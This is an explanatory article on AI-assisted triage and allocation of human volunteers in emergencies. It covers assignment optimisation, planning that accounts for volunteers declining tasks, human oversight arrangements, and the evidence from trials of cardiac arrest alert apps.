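# How AI coordinators should handle triage and allocation among human volunteers in emergencies

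## Emergencies, volunteers and the decisions an AI coordinator makes

In a large emergency, the official services can rarely reach everyone at once, so volunteers provide some of the help. They fill sandbags, check on residents door to door, clean out houses and, if trained, crew rescue boats. *Communities Responding to Disasters*, a 2017 handbook from the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience, estimates that more than 500,000 people volunteer regularly with emergency organisations in Australia. Many more help without belonging to an organisation. According to the handbook, it is not unusual for 60 to 90 per cent of a disaster's survivors to volunteer in some way. Someone has to decide which request comes first and who goes to it, and software has begun to do parts of that work.

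An AI coordinator is software that ranks requests for help, alerts volunteers or assigns them to tasks during an emergency. The human coordinator is the person responsible for the response, who can approve, change or cancel assignments. Together they make two decisions that are easy to confuse. Triage is deciding who gets help first when not everyone can be helped at once. Allocation is deciding which volunteer or resource goes to which task.

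A small flood can illustrate the difference between triage and allocation. A river has flooded and stranded two households, A and B, and both have asked for help. Two volunteer boat crews are ready to go out. One human coordinator is on duty, assisted by an AI coordinator.

Suppose two households need rescuing and there are two volunteer crews, each with a boat. If both crews can go, the coordinator only has to handle allocation, which means deciding which crew goes to which house. One crew may be nearer, while the other may be better at getting a person out through an upstairs window. If one crew drops out because its engine has failed or its members think the current is too strong, the coordinator has to triage, which means deciding which household waits. The coordinator can't decide that from information about the remaining boat alone, however complete.

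### One request, from first message to closed task

Household A's request starts as a text message. Before anyone can assess its priority, a person or a program has to read it, translate it if necessary, work out the address, and identify how many people are there and what is wrong. If a neighbour has also rung about the same house, the two reports have to be merged. These steps don't determine who gets help, but a mistake in them will affect the decisions that follow.

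Next, in triage, the AI coordinator ranks A, B and anything else waiting by how much danger the people are in and how fast it is growing. This order of need doesn't yet take the boats into account. The coordinator then allocates crews by considering that order alongside where the crews are, what they can do, how long they have been out, and whether the trip is safe for them. Help may therefore arrive in a different order from the order of need. If A is in more danger but neither crew can get across the current to reach it, a boat does more good going to B than waiting at the slipway.

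Then the crew has to agree to go. If it declines, the coordinator has to redo the allocation, but A keeps its place in the queue. If A rings back because the water has reached the stairs, the coordinator has to redo the triage, and a boat already on its way to B may have to turn round.

The task continues after household A is on dry land. The Cabinet Office's *Planning the coordination of spontaneous volunteers in emergencies* (2019), the British government's guidance for people who turn up to help unannounced, requires organisers to account for every volunteer at the end of the day, debrief them and sign them out. A boat crew needs at least as much, so the system should keep the job open until the crew has been accounted for, debriefed and signed out.

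Triage and allocation also go wrong in different ways. Under-triage means treating a true emergency as minor. For example, a caller mentions water in the kitchen but not the relative upstairs who depends on an oxygen machine, so the coordinator ranks the request too low. Over-triage means treating a minor case as an emergency. This is safer for the household concerned, but it uses a boat that someone else then does not get. Allocation can fail even when the ranking is good, as when the right household comes first but the crew that arrives has no means of getting anyone out.

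### How volunteers differ from paid crews

Much emergency dispatch software was developed for ambulance and fire crews, who, unlike many volunteers, work shifts, have known qualifications and go where the dispatcher sends them.

The number of volunteers is hard to predict. Some respond to an appeal, but according to the Cabinet Office, most arrive because they want to get involved, come as near to the scene as they can, and expect to be useful straight away. They also leave when they like. In a flood, some are victims themselves and have their own homes to see to. Volunteers can turn down a task without breaking a contract, so an assignment is only an offer until they accept it. AIDR notes that many people see themselves as just lending a hand, may not want to be managed, and may ignore messages addressed to "volunteers".

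The coordinator often cannot check volunteers' skills. In *Spontaneous volunteers*, Shaw, Smith and colleagues (2015) studied English floods for the government's environment department through 62 interviews and three local case studies, with fieldwork that included the winter floods of 2013–14. They found that emergency managers sometimes turned away people with specialist skills because they could not verify the qualifications, and gave many of those they did accept low-level work with little responsibility. An entry such as "nurse" or "experienced boat handler" in a volunteer database may therefore be only the volunteer's own unverified claim.

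The organisation also has duties to its volunteers. The Cabinet Office advises that people who turn up to help should work under supervision, in most emergencies only in daylight, and should be over 18 during the response phase. Nobody should give them a task whose risk assessment is in doubt. Supervisors should watch for anyone struggling, enforce breaks and pull people out early when a situation turns dangerous. Research that Shaw and colleagues reviewed suggests that the psychological effects of emergency work may last longer in untrained volunteers than in professionals. A rule that sends the nearest free person to the neediest household could breach most of this guidance.

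It could also create a legal duty. The Cabinet Office warns that if an organisation accepts a stranger's offer of help and tells that person what to do, a court may treat the organisation as a temporary employer and hold it liable. The guidance does not discuss AI, but a text message from an AI coordinator telling someone to go to a particular street looks much like such an instruction. The insurance does not, however, cover people who deploy themselves without the responders' knowledge.

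How much this matters depends on the type of volunteer. Trained volunteers belong to an organisation, such as the Red Cross or a lifeboat service, that knows what they can do and vouches for them. Membership of a voluntary organisation is not enough by itself, since charity shop staff, for example, may have no experience of emergencies. App-registered volunteers have signed up in advance, usually with a phone number and some account of their skills, and hear from the system only when something happens near them, as with phone apps that summon people trained in resuscitation to a cardiac arrest. The coordinator knows something about them beforehand, but not whether they will be available when an emergency happens.

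A spontaneous volunteer is someone who turns up to help without belonging to a response organisation. This group overlaps with app-registered volunteers, because ISO 22319, the international standard on the subject, also counts people who expressed an interest before the incident, according to a summary by LINKS Community Center, a European site for disaster practitioners. The standard includes retired responders and people who help remotely as well. For software, a more important distinction is the one Shaw and colleagues draw between spontaneous volunteers who report to officials at the scene and "freelancers", who work out of the officials' sight. An AI coordinator that has data only on registered people will miss the freelancers, and may send a boat to a house that neighbours emptied an hour ago.

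Both crews in the flood example are trained. Under the British guidance, a passer-by with a dinghy would get unskilled work under a supervisor, perhaps filling sandbags, even if the coordinator urgently needed a third boat.

### Who decides

In many emergency operations rooms, different people already handle triage and allocation. In the British arrangements that Cabinet Office guidance describes, multi-agency coordinating groups decide whether to use spontaneous volunteers, and tactical commanders set out what needs doing. A volunteer coordinator and the task supervisors then match people to that work, based on the commanders' requirements, the risk assessment and each person's ability. Separate assessment staff judge whether a newcomer is suitable, and someone must record the reason for any rejection. Senior staff therefore set most of the priorities, while staff closer to the work, who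 can see the volunteers in person, choose who does each task. A digital form may speed up registration, but the guidance keeps the face-to-face assessment even for people who have filled one in.

On paper, local authorities were responsible for involving volunteers, but Shaw and colleagues found that many emergency managers seemed unaware of this. "Who has responsibility" was among the main questions the managers wanted guidance to answer. An AI coordinator working with such managers has no settled authority to report to. The flood example avoids this difficulty by putting one human coordinator in charge of both decisions.

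Even when one person is in charge, that person can oversee the software in two different ways. A human is in the loop when each decision needs a person's approval before it takes effect. The AI coordinator might propose sending the first crew to A, but the crew doesn't go until the person in charge agrees. A human is on the loop when the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The crew would already have its message, so the person in charge would have to notice a mistake and call the boat back. The same ranking software can run either way, so no one can tell how much it decides from a description of the software alone.

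### How far AI is in use

The newest figures come from Carey (2026), in *Survey*, which reported on 3 December that 42% of American emergency (911) call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That percentage combines centres that run AI on every call with those still comparing products. Respondents thought AI should start with call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. These opinions don't show how many centres use AI for each task.

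*What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, a September 2025 article on the technology news site Built In, reported how call centres already using AI were applying it. One in four used it for transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated call triage or virtual assistants. Staff shortages are one reason for this interest in AI. In a survey of 1,379 call-centre staff that the article cites, 74% reported unfilled posts.

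Transcription and translation affect what the coordinator can read, while ranking affects who waits and assignment affects who goes out on the water. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated Into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, also lists call triage separately from the language tasks, though it treats all of them as support for human staff. The difference matters most when the software makes a mistake, because a wrong ranking is harder to notice than a wrong transcript. Anyone can check a doubtful transcript against a recording kept beside it, but a call wrongly ranked low looks like any other call further down the list.

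The language tasks can also cause harm, because ranking depends on them. Seattle's fire department began using AI on live medical 911 calls in 2023. EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) recounts that the public did not hear of it for more than two years. In November 2026, FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) added that a 2019 memo had warned of bias by accent, disability and race, that nobody had dealt with the warning before the technology went live, and that experts wanted the department to suspend its use until a public evaluation was complete. Neither report establishes that the system treated callers unequally. But if software understands one accent less well than another, its errors can put callers in the wrong place in the queue.

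Some centres have gone further and let AI sort the calls themselves, mostly where the stakes are low. *Celebrating the Professionals Who Answer the Call* (Roth, 2026) describes a visit to Fairfax County, Virginia, which uses AI to triage non-emergency calls and is adding transcription and translation. A regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts is phasing in AI for non-emergency calls, with support for several languages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). In Orleans Parish, Louisiana, AI takes over triage when every call-taker is busy, mainly for calls from close to an incident the centre already knows about, according to NTIA, the American telecommunications agency. No call-taker is then free to approve each decision, so this is presumably a human on the loop at best. The system sorts calls but does not choose who responds.

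Humanitarian agencies use AI at a larger scale and a greater distance from the individual household. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes several projects. Utkar writes for Omdena, a company that develops such systems, and so has an interest in them, though the account is frank about failures. In Bangladesh, a model compared rainfall with the patterns that had preceded earlier floods and flagged districts at rising risk, which in some instances brought planning discussions forward by several days. Elsewhere, response teams used language software to extract the location, urgency and type of need from incoming emails, situation reports and social media posts. An AI coordinator does something similar with household A's text message, and rating urgency effectively ranks the requests. Informal phrasing, misinformation and the variety of languages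 made the software less accurate.

Utkar also reports that in several projects the places with the weakest data were among the most vulnerable, and the models sometimes underestimated their risk. Analysts learned to flag these regions for a closer look instead of moving them down the list. The same error arises in a flooded town when a street loses its phone signal. Residents can't send messages, so a system that ranks messages will treat the street as having no problems.

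SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) is a review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission. It found AI strong at standardised, data-heavy work such as early warning and reading damage from satellite images, but not yet well suited to new situations or to moral choices and trade-offs. The finding about new situations may already be out of date, because models have improved a good deal in the year since. Better models are less likely to change the finding about trade-offs. Deciding which of two households to send the only boat to depends on what people think matters, as well as on data such as when the water will reach each one.

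The research is thinner still on assignment, the step that sends a particular person to a particular place. In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) reviewed 51 studies and tried to exclude purely theoretical ones. But the work they grouped under task and resource coordination is still mostly models, simulations and concepts, such as a planner for teams of robots, a simulation of bottlenecks in emergency workflows, and a scheme for emergency logistics with no performance results. Unlike robots and relief supplies, volunteers can turn down a task or go home, and a system that assigns them has to plan for both.

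## Matching volunteers to tasks

Allocation is easier than triage to express mathematically. Operations research, the field that studies how to use limited resources well, treats it as an optimisation problem. A program takes a list of tasks, a list of volunteers and some facts about both. It rules out assignments that would break a fixed rule, called a constraint, and searches the rest for the set with the highest score, which is calculated using a formula called the objective. People have to supply the constraints and the objective, and the quality of the assignments depends on these and on the input data.

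### The assignment formula

Let i stand for a task and j for a volunteer or crew. The program has to choose a value for each xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if j goes to i and 0 otherwise. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that j reaches i in time, and wᵢ is how much task i matters, the simplest version is:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ pᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

with Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every crew j, and Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every task i.

The first line sums the weighted chances of success across all assignments. The constraints limit each crew to one task at a time and each task to one crew.

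Many tasks need a team, and some volunteers aren't fit to join one. *Spontaneous Volunteer Task Assignment in the Acute Phase of Disaster Response* (Özel, Sezen and Balcıoğlu, 2026) extends the formula to cover both problems and tests it on simulated disasters. In the paper's model, a task counts as covered only when it has its full team of one to three people. The program can't assign anyone who is unavailable, would arrive after the task's time limit, would work more than 12 hours in total, or scores 0.8 or more on a fatigue scale from 0 to 1.

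The program treats skills more loosely, penalizing a plan for each required skill that nobody on the team has. But the model multiplies the penalty for an uncovered task by a million, so the program will send an unskilled team rather than none. That is reasonable for handing out blankets, but for household A it could mean sending people who have never handled a boat. Boat handling therefore has to be a constraint, so that the program leaves the task open and alerts the human coordinator when nobody qualifies. Someone has to decide whether each skill in the database should be a constraint or a penalty, preferably before the emergency.

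### Two crews and two households

Suppose the AI coordinator has estimated each crew's chance of reaching each household in time.

| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Crew 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Crew 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

An obvious rule is to take the likeliest rescue first. Crew 1 goes to A, with a probability of 0.9. That leaves crew 2 for B, with a probability of 0.2, and the expected number of rescues is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. If the program considers both boats together, it sends crew 1 to B and crew 2 to A, for 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. (No single flood produces one and a half rescues. The figure is the average over many floods like this one.)

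Crew 1 is better than crew 2 at either house, but by only 0.2 at A compared with 0.6 at B, so it adds more at B. A greedy rule, which fills one task at a time, doesn't account for this because it doesn't include a comparison of how each crew would do elsewhere.

The better plan lowers household A's chance from 0.9 to 0.7 in order to raise B's from 0.2 to 0.8. With equal weights, the exchange is clearly worth it. If A's weight is more than three times B's, perhaps because more people are trapped there, the first plan scores higher. Travel data cannot determine what the weights should be.

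Greedy rules do not always perform this much worse. Özel and colleagues compared their optimiser with a greedy rule that filled one task at a time, choosing volunteers by skill first and travel time second. The two covered a similar share of tasks, but in the largest scenario the greedy rule's skill match was 7%, against 11% for the optimiser. Both figures are very low because there were more than three tasks per volunteer at the start and the optimiser sent everybody out regardless of fit. The optimiser completed 84% of the tasks in that scenario, but a task counted as complete whether or not the team had the right skills.

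### Volunteers who come and go

The formula assumes a fixed list of volunteers, but at a real disaster the list keeps changing. NC State's *Research Helps Volunteers Do the Most Good After a Disaster* describes two models of this, built by Maria Mayorga of North Carolina State University, Emmett Lodree of the University of Alabama and their colleagues. The models are based on queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. A simple queue has a fixed staff and customers who arrive at random, but here the staff are spontaneous volunteers, who also arrive and leave at random.

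To find the best place for each newcomer, the researchers used a Markov decision process. This is a model in which a system moves between states, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action taken. A state might be "six people clearing the first street, two clearing the second, and this much debris left on each". Each arrival, departure or finished job leads to a new state. The standard way to solve such a model is to give every state s a value:

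V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate benefit of action a, P is the probability that s′ comes next, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less. The best action gives the largest total. This choice therefore accounts for what may happen next, such as half the volunteers on one street going home at lunchtime.

Listing every state soon becomes impractical, and a relief manager may have no computer, so the researchers looked for simple rules that came close to the optimum. For debris clearing, where the amount of work is known at the outset, they recommend "Fewest Volunteers", which sends each newcomer to the task with the fewest people. It probably works because when people leave, work stops first at thinly staffed sites.

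The rule suits relief distribution badly, because the work keeps arriving there, as well as the volunteers. The team instead recommends "Largest Weighted Demand", which sends the newcomer to the task with the largest amount of remaining work multiplied by importance. An alternative is "Largest Queue Clearing Time", which picks the task that would take its current volunteers longest to finish. The two rules can send a newcomer to different tasks. Suppose 60 people are queuing for water, which has an importance of 3, and 100 for cleaning supplies, which have an importance of 1. Weighted demand is 180 for water and 100 for supplies, so the newcomer hands out water. But if ten volunteers are already handing out water and two are handing out supplies, and each serves 12 people an hour, the water queue will clear in half an hour and the supplies queue in over four hours. Largest Queue Clearing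 Time would therefore send the newcomer to supplies.

Mayorga says the clearing-time rule did well in every case the team tested, but recommends weighted demand for most situations because it is easier to work out quickly. Software can do the arithmetic quickly, so an AI coordinator could use the clearing-time rule if someone records how fast each queue is moving.

Neither study covers the boats. The 2017 debris model was for fairly stable recovery work, and rules based on head counts don't account for what each volunteer can do.

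### Scheduling thousands of people

Filling sandbags along a river may take thousands of people with different skills and available hours. Sperling and Schryen had already written an exact model that assigns people to tasks and schedules when they work, but it was too slow for large disasters. *A priority-driven constructive heuristic for assigning and scheduling spontaneous volunteers* (Sperling, 2026) offers a heuristic, a faster method that gives a good answer but doesn't guarantee the best one.

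Both methods rank several goals in strict order. The first is to fill as many places as possible on top-priority tasks, with earlier hours counting for more. The second is to do the same for the remaining tasks. The third is to spread people evenly across activities, measuring each activity's staffing as the number of people assigned divided by the number required. No gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. If household A were in a higher class than B, crew 1 would go to A for the extra 0.2, regardless of the effect on B.

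The heuristic first orders volunteers by how scarce their skills are, to avoid using the few drivers for work that anyone can do. It then repeats one cycle. It takes the highest priority class that still has empty places, finds the earliest half-hour with a gap, and picks the activity in that half-hour with the lowest staffing, adjusted for priority. Next it finds everyone who has the required skill, is free, can get there, and has working time left. It assigns whoever can start soonest, for as long a stretch as possible. It drops the slot if nobody qualifies, and it never undoes an assignment.

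Sperling tested the heuristic on simulations based on the 2013 flood in Halle, Germany. There were 16 scenarios, each run ten times with 20 half-hourly updates, for a total of 3,200 problems. The largest had 10,000 volunteers and 27 tasks, mostly sandbagging, meals and care. The heuristic was typically within 1% of the answer from Gurobi, a commercial solver, on the first goal and within 3% on the second. It did worse at spreading people between priority levels, where the median shortfall was 21% and a quarter of cases were off by 68% or more. Some of those percentages exaggerate the problem, because the best possible imbalance was close to zero, so even a small difference produced a large percentage.

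The heuristic's advantage was speed. It took about two minutes in the median case and never more than seven, while the exact method overran the 30 minutes available between updates in 61.8% of the problems. The exact method spent much of its time rebuilding the mathematical model at each update, before the solver could start.

The heuristic is another greedy rule. It comes close to the optimum in Halle, probably because so many of the volunteers are interchangeable. One job there needed 810 people to carry sandbags, and swapping one carrier for another hardly matters. The result does not carry over to the two boat crews, because they are unlike each other. There are only two ways to give each household a boat, so the program can score both.

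The other difficulty is that the situation changes. Sperling's model keeps existing assignments fixed at each update and finds work only for people who are free. This would suit sandbag crews, but it would stop a boat on its way to B from turning round when the water reached the stairs at A. In *Dynamic resource allocation and coordination for high-load crisis volunteer management*, Garcia, Rabadi and Handy (2018) let their program change earlier assignments but penalise disruption to keep it as small as possible. They also found exact solutions quickly for problems of realistic size, so the slowness in the Halle tests is not a general property of exact methods. For the boats, a penalty on changes fits better than a ban, because it would still let a crew turn round to rescue a drowning family while discouraging changes that save only two minutes.

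### Planning for refusals

In the flood example, the plan worth 1.5 depends on crew 2 agreeing to go to A. Suppose crew 1 will go anywhere, but there is an even chance that crew 2 will refuse. If the coordinator messages both crews at the same time and crew 1 is already heading for B when crew 2 refuses, only the 0.8 from B remains, so the average is 1.15. If the coordinator instead holds crew 1 back until crew 2 answers, a refusal still leaves time for the other plan, worth 1.1. This raises the average to 1.3, minus any value lost by waiting. If both messages go out at the same time and crew 2's chance of agreeing is below about 43%, the coordinator does better to start with the plan worth 1.1.

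*Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response* (Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2015) describes a planner that accounts for possible refusals in advance. The usual approach is to make the best plan assuming everyone will obey, then replan when someone refuses. Replanning takes time, and the new plan may be no more acceptable than the old one.

Their planner is also a Markov decision process, with refusals added. For each plan, it needs the probability that a particular group of people will refuse while the rest accept. If everyone accepts, the plan goes ahead and the situation changes. If anyone refuses, the situation stays as it was, the refusal count goes up, the plan loses points, and the planner proposes something else. With eight people and up to three refusals each, tracking refusals multiplies the number of states by about 6,561, so the program works in two passes. It first searches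 for good plans as though nobody refused. It then goes back through them, works out what to propose after each possible refusal, and lowers the value of plans that people are likely to turn down.

In a simulated disaster with eight responders, 17 tasks and a spreading radioactive cloud, this planner was faster than ordinary replanning and scored at least 28 points more out of a possible 170, nearly the value of three completed tasks. The simulation probably favored the planner, since it seems to have had the same refusal probabilities that were used to simulate people's refusals.

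Wu and colleagues compared the two methods with real people in two half-hour games, each with a different group of eight players who received instructions by phone. With ordinary replanning, the players refused instructions eight times and finished 75% of the tasks in 19 minutes. With the new planner, nobody refused, and the players finished 80% in 17 minutes. Because each method was used in only one game, differences between the groups could explain the results, and the researchers do not present them as statistically conclusive.

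The refusal patterns the planner learned may be more useful than the scores. In earlier trials by the same researchers, every refusal came when the plan would have split an existing team or paired people who were far apart. Their main series of trials used AtomicOrchid, a location-based game described in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* by Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues. The new planner tended to keep teams together. A simple rule against splitting teams might have produced much of the same benefit, and a volunteer organisation could adopt that rule without any refusal data.

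Two assumptions in the model do not suit volunteers. One is that people who have used up their three refusals must accept the next plan, but volunteers can go home instead. The other is that a refusal leaves the situation as it was. If crew 2 refuses A because the current is too strong, crew 1 is probably less likely to get through too, and the program should revise its estimates before it proposes anything else. It should at least ask why the crew refused. A planner that only learns who tends to say yes may also give the worst trips to the people least willing to refuse.

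### Where the matching goes wrong

All these methods find a good answer to the problem as someone entered it. A missing task is the most harmful error in that entry and the hardest to notice. Suppose a third household, C, has lost its phone signal, and crew 2 could reach it with probability 0.9. The best plan would then send crew 1 to A and crew 2 to C, for 1.8 expected rescues. A program with only A and B on its list will still report 1.5 as the best possible result, which is correct for that list.

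The urgency of a task can also change while it waits. In the model by Özel and colleagues, an unassigned task moves up one urgency level every half-hour, to a maximum of four. Any task left waiting for an hour and a half therefore reaches the top level, where a wet carpet is treated as being as urgent as a person stranded on a roof. Tasks also never expire in the model. The researchers acknowledge that in reality a patient may die before help comes, and they suggest modelling this in future work.

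Locations go out of date within minutes on moving water. If crew 1 has drifted downstream since its last report and its true chance at B is 0.3, the joint plan yields 1.0, less than the greedy one. Only a large error matters here, because the joint plan stays ahead until that chance falls below 0.4, but with dozens of crews the margins between plans are often much smaller. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it tends to pick the pairings whose chances have been overestimated.

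The simulations simplify travel, so they offer little reassurance about dispatching volunteers based on old positions. Sperling gives every new volunteer the same one-hour journey to the first task. Özel and colleagues calculate travel time from straight-line distance at 20 kilometres an hour, which ignores obstacles such as a washed-out bridge. An AI coordinator that has only an old position for a crew should ask the crew where it is before sending it anywhere.

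The simulations also treat every skill entry as true, and a boat-handling constraint doesn't protect anyone if the entry is wrong. Sperling's skill categories come from KUBAS, a system in which volunteers choose their own skills from a list of general types such as "heavy physical work". Özel and colleagues give each volunteer a reliability score, but someone who has just arrived has no record to base one on.

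The objective can also leave out a harm. Suppose crew 2 has a one in ten chance of capsizing on the way to A. The plan still scores 1.5, because the formula counts only rescued households. Fatigue limits and maximum hours protect volunteers from exhaustion, but neither Sperling's model nor that of Özel and colleagues includes the danger of the task. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, responders can die in the radioactive cloud, but the scoring they describe rewards completed tasks and penalises refusals, so a death seems to affect the planner's score only through the work that person would have done.

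The formula can account for the crew's safety in two ways. The program can subtract points for danger, which lets it accept a high risk to the crew if the rescue is valuable enough. Or the human coordinator can set a limit on risk that applies however valuable the rescue is. If the limit on the chance of a capsize were one in twenty, the program would rule out crew 2's trip to A and return to the plan worth 1.1.

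## Deciding which volunteers to alert, and how often

The matching methods start from a list of people who are free to help, which the AI coordinator usually has to get by sending out an alert and seeing who accepts. Suppose the human coordinator wants two people to knock on doors in a street near household B, and the town has 400 volunteers registered on the app. If the system alerts all of them and one in ten accepts, 40 people set out for a job that needs two. Some of them will drive through floodwater, and their cars may block the slipway. The alert will have interrupted the other 360 for nothing. After a few weeks of this, many volunteers would mute the app.

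Alerting too few people also raises the risk that no one accepts. If each person accepts with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people accepts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 20%, that chance is 49% with three alerts and 89% with ten. The tenth alert adds less than three percentage points but interrupts its recipient as much as the first.

Most of the evidence on alerts comes from phone apps that alert volunteers to cardiac arrests. The apps described here choose volunteers by fixed rules, without AI, but an AI coordinator would have to go through the same steps.

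### How a cardiac arrest alert works

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. Irreversible brain damage accelerates after about four minutes unless someone starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), according to Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. CPR is mainly chest compressions, which keep some blood moving. A bystander may also be able to restart a normal rhythm with a public defibrillator, which gives the heart an electric shock.

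The call-taker questions the caller and picks a dispatch code, such as "not breathing at all", and the software sends an alert if that code is on its list. A short list misses some cardiac arrests. Fabianek, Felzen and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of smartphone-dispatched CPR-trained volunteers on OHCA outcomes*, studied an app in Aachen, Germany, that at first responded only to the keyword "resuscitation". In 2021 the city added a keyword for unconscious people who were breathing abnormally. The share of arrests that triggered an alert rose from 19% in 2017 to 56% in 2023, with the sharpest increase after that change. A longer list can also send volunteers to calls that aren't arrests. Brooks, Tallon and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial*, explain that the organisers of a trial in Columbus, Ohio, dropped "Unconscious Person"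 and "Unconscious Overdose" from their list because so few of those calls were arrests.

Next, the software looks for volunteers within a set radius. In the Australian state of Victoria, which uses an app called GoodSAM, the radius is 500 metres in the city and 5 kilometres in regional areas (Delardes, Gregers and colleagues, 2025, *Smartphone‐activated volunteer responders and survival to discharge*). In a flood, a volunteer 300 metres from household B may be on the other bank, half an hour away by road.

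The apps differ in how many people they alert. GoodSAM starts with the three nearest volunteers and keeps alerting others until three have accepted. The Danish app alerts a fixed number, regardless of how they respond. Delardes and colleagues think the Danish method is probably faster, because later alerts don't have to wait for replies, while GoodSAM's method ensures three acceptances if three people are available. PulsePoint, an American app, alerts everyone within about 400 metres who has opted in. It sounds an alarm even on a muted phone, unless the user has turned that feature off, and no call-taker has to approve the alert. In Victoria, the dispatch centre can cancel an alert if the scene turns out to be unsafe, which puts a human on the loop.

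Volunteers can then accept or decline. In Aachen, up to three can accept. The app directs the first two straight to the patient and the third to collect a defibrillator on the way.

Many alerts never lead to a volunteer starting CPR. Over six years in Aachen there were 852 resuscitations. The app sent an alert in only 312 of them, because the call-taker had not recognised the arrest in the other 540. At least one volunteer accepted in 158 cases, but the ambulance got there first in 57 of those. Volunteers started the resuscitation in the remaining 101 cases, or 12% of the total. Recruiting more volunteers would not have helped in the 540 cases without an alert, which were the largest loss.

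### Effects on patients

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether alerts help. The trial randomly selects which emergencies trigger an alert, so patients with and without an alert should otherwise be alike on average. A difference in outcome larger than chance would produce is therefore an effect of the alert.

The first such trial ran in Stockholm from April 2012 to December 2013. *CPR before EMS arrival beneficial cellphone dispatch of laypersons effective* (2015), from the medical news site Healio, describes a system that located volunteers by their mobile phones and could summon those within 500 metres. The system had 9,828 CPR-trained volunteers, and the trial covered 667 cardiac arrests. According to Pagnoni and colleagues, bystanders gave CPR to 62% of patients (188 of 305) when the system sent alerts and to 48% (172 of 360) when it did not. Survival did not rise significantly.

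The later Swedish trial, SAMBA, alerted volunteers to all 947 patients and varied only the volunteers' instructions (Berglund, Hollenberg and colleagues, 2023, *Effect of Smartphone Dispatch of Volunteer Responders on Automated External Defibrillators*). In one group, the app sent the nearest volunteer to start CPR and four others to fetch defibrillators (Penna, Magliocca and colleagues, 2023, *One-Year Review in Cardiac Arrest*). In the other, everyone went straight to the patient. Bystanders attached a defibrillator to 13.2% of patients in the first group and 9.5% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Because SAMBA alerted volunteers to every patient, it can't show whether alerts work. It does show that volunteers may accept an alert and then do something else, since compliance with the instructions was only 31%.

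The largest trial, HeartRunner, reported its results in August 2026. Researchers randomised emergency calls about 2,060 suspected cardiac arrests in and around Copenhagen (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). Where volunteers were three to nine minutes away, alerts raised the rate of bystander CPR from 75% to 86% and defibrillator use from 6% to 14%. But 30-day survival in that group was 13% with alerts and 14% without. Where volunteers were less than three minutes away, it was 15% with alerts and 17% without. Neither difference in survival was statistically significant. Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, thinks alerts didn't improve survival because ambulances arrived in about seven minutes, which left volunteers little time to make a difference.

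Studies without randomisation are harder to interpret. Delardes and colleagues analysed 9,196 cardiac arrests in Victoria between 2018 and 2023. After adjusting for age, location, ambulance delay and several other factors, they found that the odds of surviving to leave hospital were 37% higher (95% confidence interval 2% to 85%) when a volunteer arrived before the ambulance than when no volunteer came. Volunteers who arrived after the ambulance made no measurable difference. The data did not include the patients' other illnesses or the volunteers' training, and the researchers say their study cannot establish causation.

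In Aachen, Fabianek and colleagues found no overall gain. 41% of patients regained a pulse when volunteers started CPR, and 42% when ambulance crews did. Volunteers seemed to do better with patients under 60 and worse with those over 80, but the groups were small and neither difference was significant. The researchers suspect that volunteers start CPR on some very old patients whom ambulance crews would not try to revive, for instance because of a "do not resuscitate" order. If so, the volunteers' group included more people whom nobody could have saved, and the comparison understates how well volunteers do.

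The Victorian and Danish results may be compatible. Starting from a survival rate of 11%, a 37% increase in the odds is a gain of about 3.5 percentage points, but only for patients whom a volunteer reaches first. In Aachen, volunteers arrived first in about a third of alerts. If the same were true in Copenhagen, alerts would raise survival by about one point, which a trial of 2,060 patients could easily miss. The Danish result is equally consistent with no effect on survival.

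PulsePoint has its own randomised trial, in Columbus and British Columbia. By May 2025 it had enrolled 288 of the 340 patients it needed, and Brooks and colleagues expected to finish that December. TrialX's *The PulsePoint Study* lists the trial as no longer recruiting, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026. More than 5,300 American communities already had the app by mid-2025. Brooks and colleagues call such wide adoption without more trial evidence "problematic", partly because studies that compare cases with and without alerts can mislead. Alerts tend to go out in crowded places, where a passer-by is more likely to help anyway.

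The randomised evidence supports only the claim that alerts get more people to help before the professionals arrive. The benefit may be larger in a flood, when official help can be hours away, but none of these trials tested that. For now, an AI coordinator should alert people who can arrive before the professionals and call them off when they no longer can. This is difficult even though GoodSAM tells volunteers when the ambulance has arrived. In Victoria, the ambulance got there first in about half of the cases that volunteers attended.

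### False alarms, injuries and distress

Volunteers often find something other than what the alert described. Blackwood, Daya and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of non-cardiac arrest PulsePoint activations in public and private settings*, followed up 1,779 emergency calls that triggered PulsePoint in four American communities. In 1,023 of those calls (58%), the patient was not in cardiac arrest. In another 261 (15%), the patient was already dead and received no resuscitation. Only 495 (28%) involved the kind of emergency the app is meant for.

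Many of the false alarms were still emergencies, such as seizures, overdoses and choking, and ambulances took about three-quarters of these patients to hospital. A volunteer who can only do CPR is of limited use to most of them. In 48 cases there was no medical problem, and some of those people were asleep.

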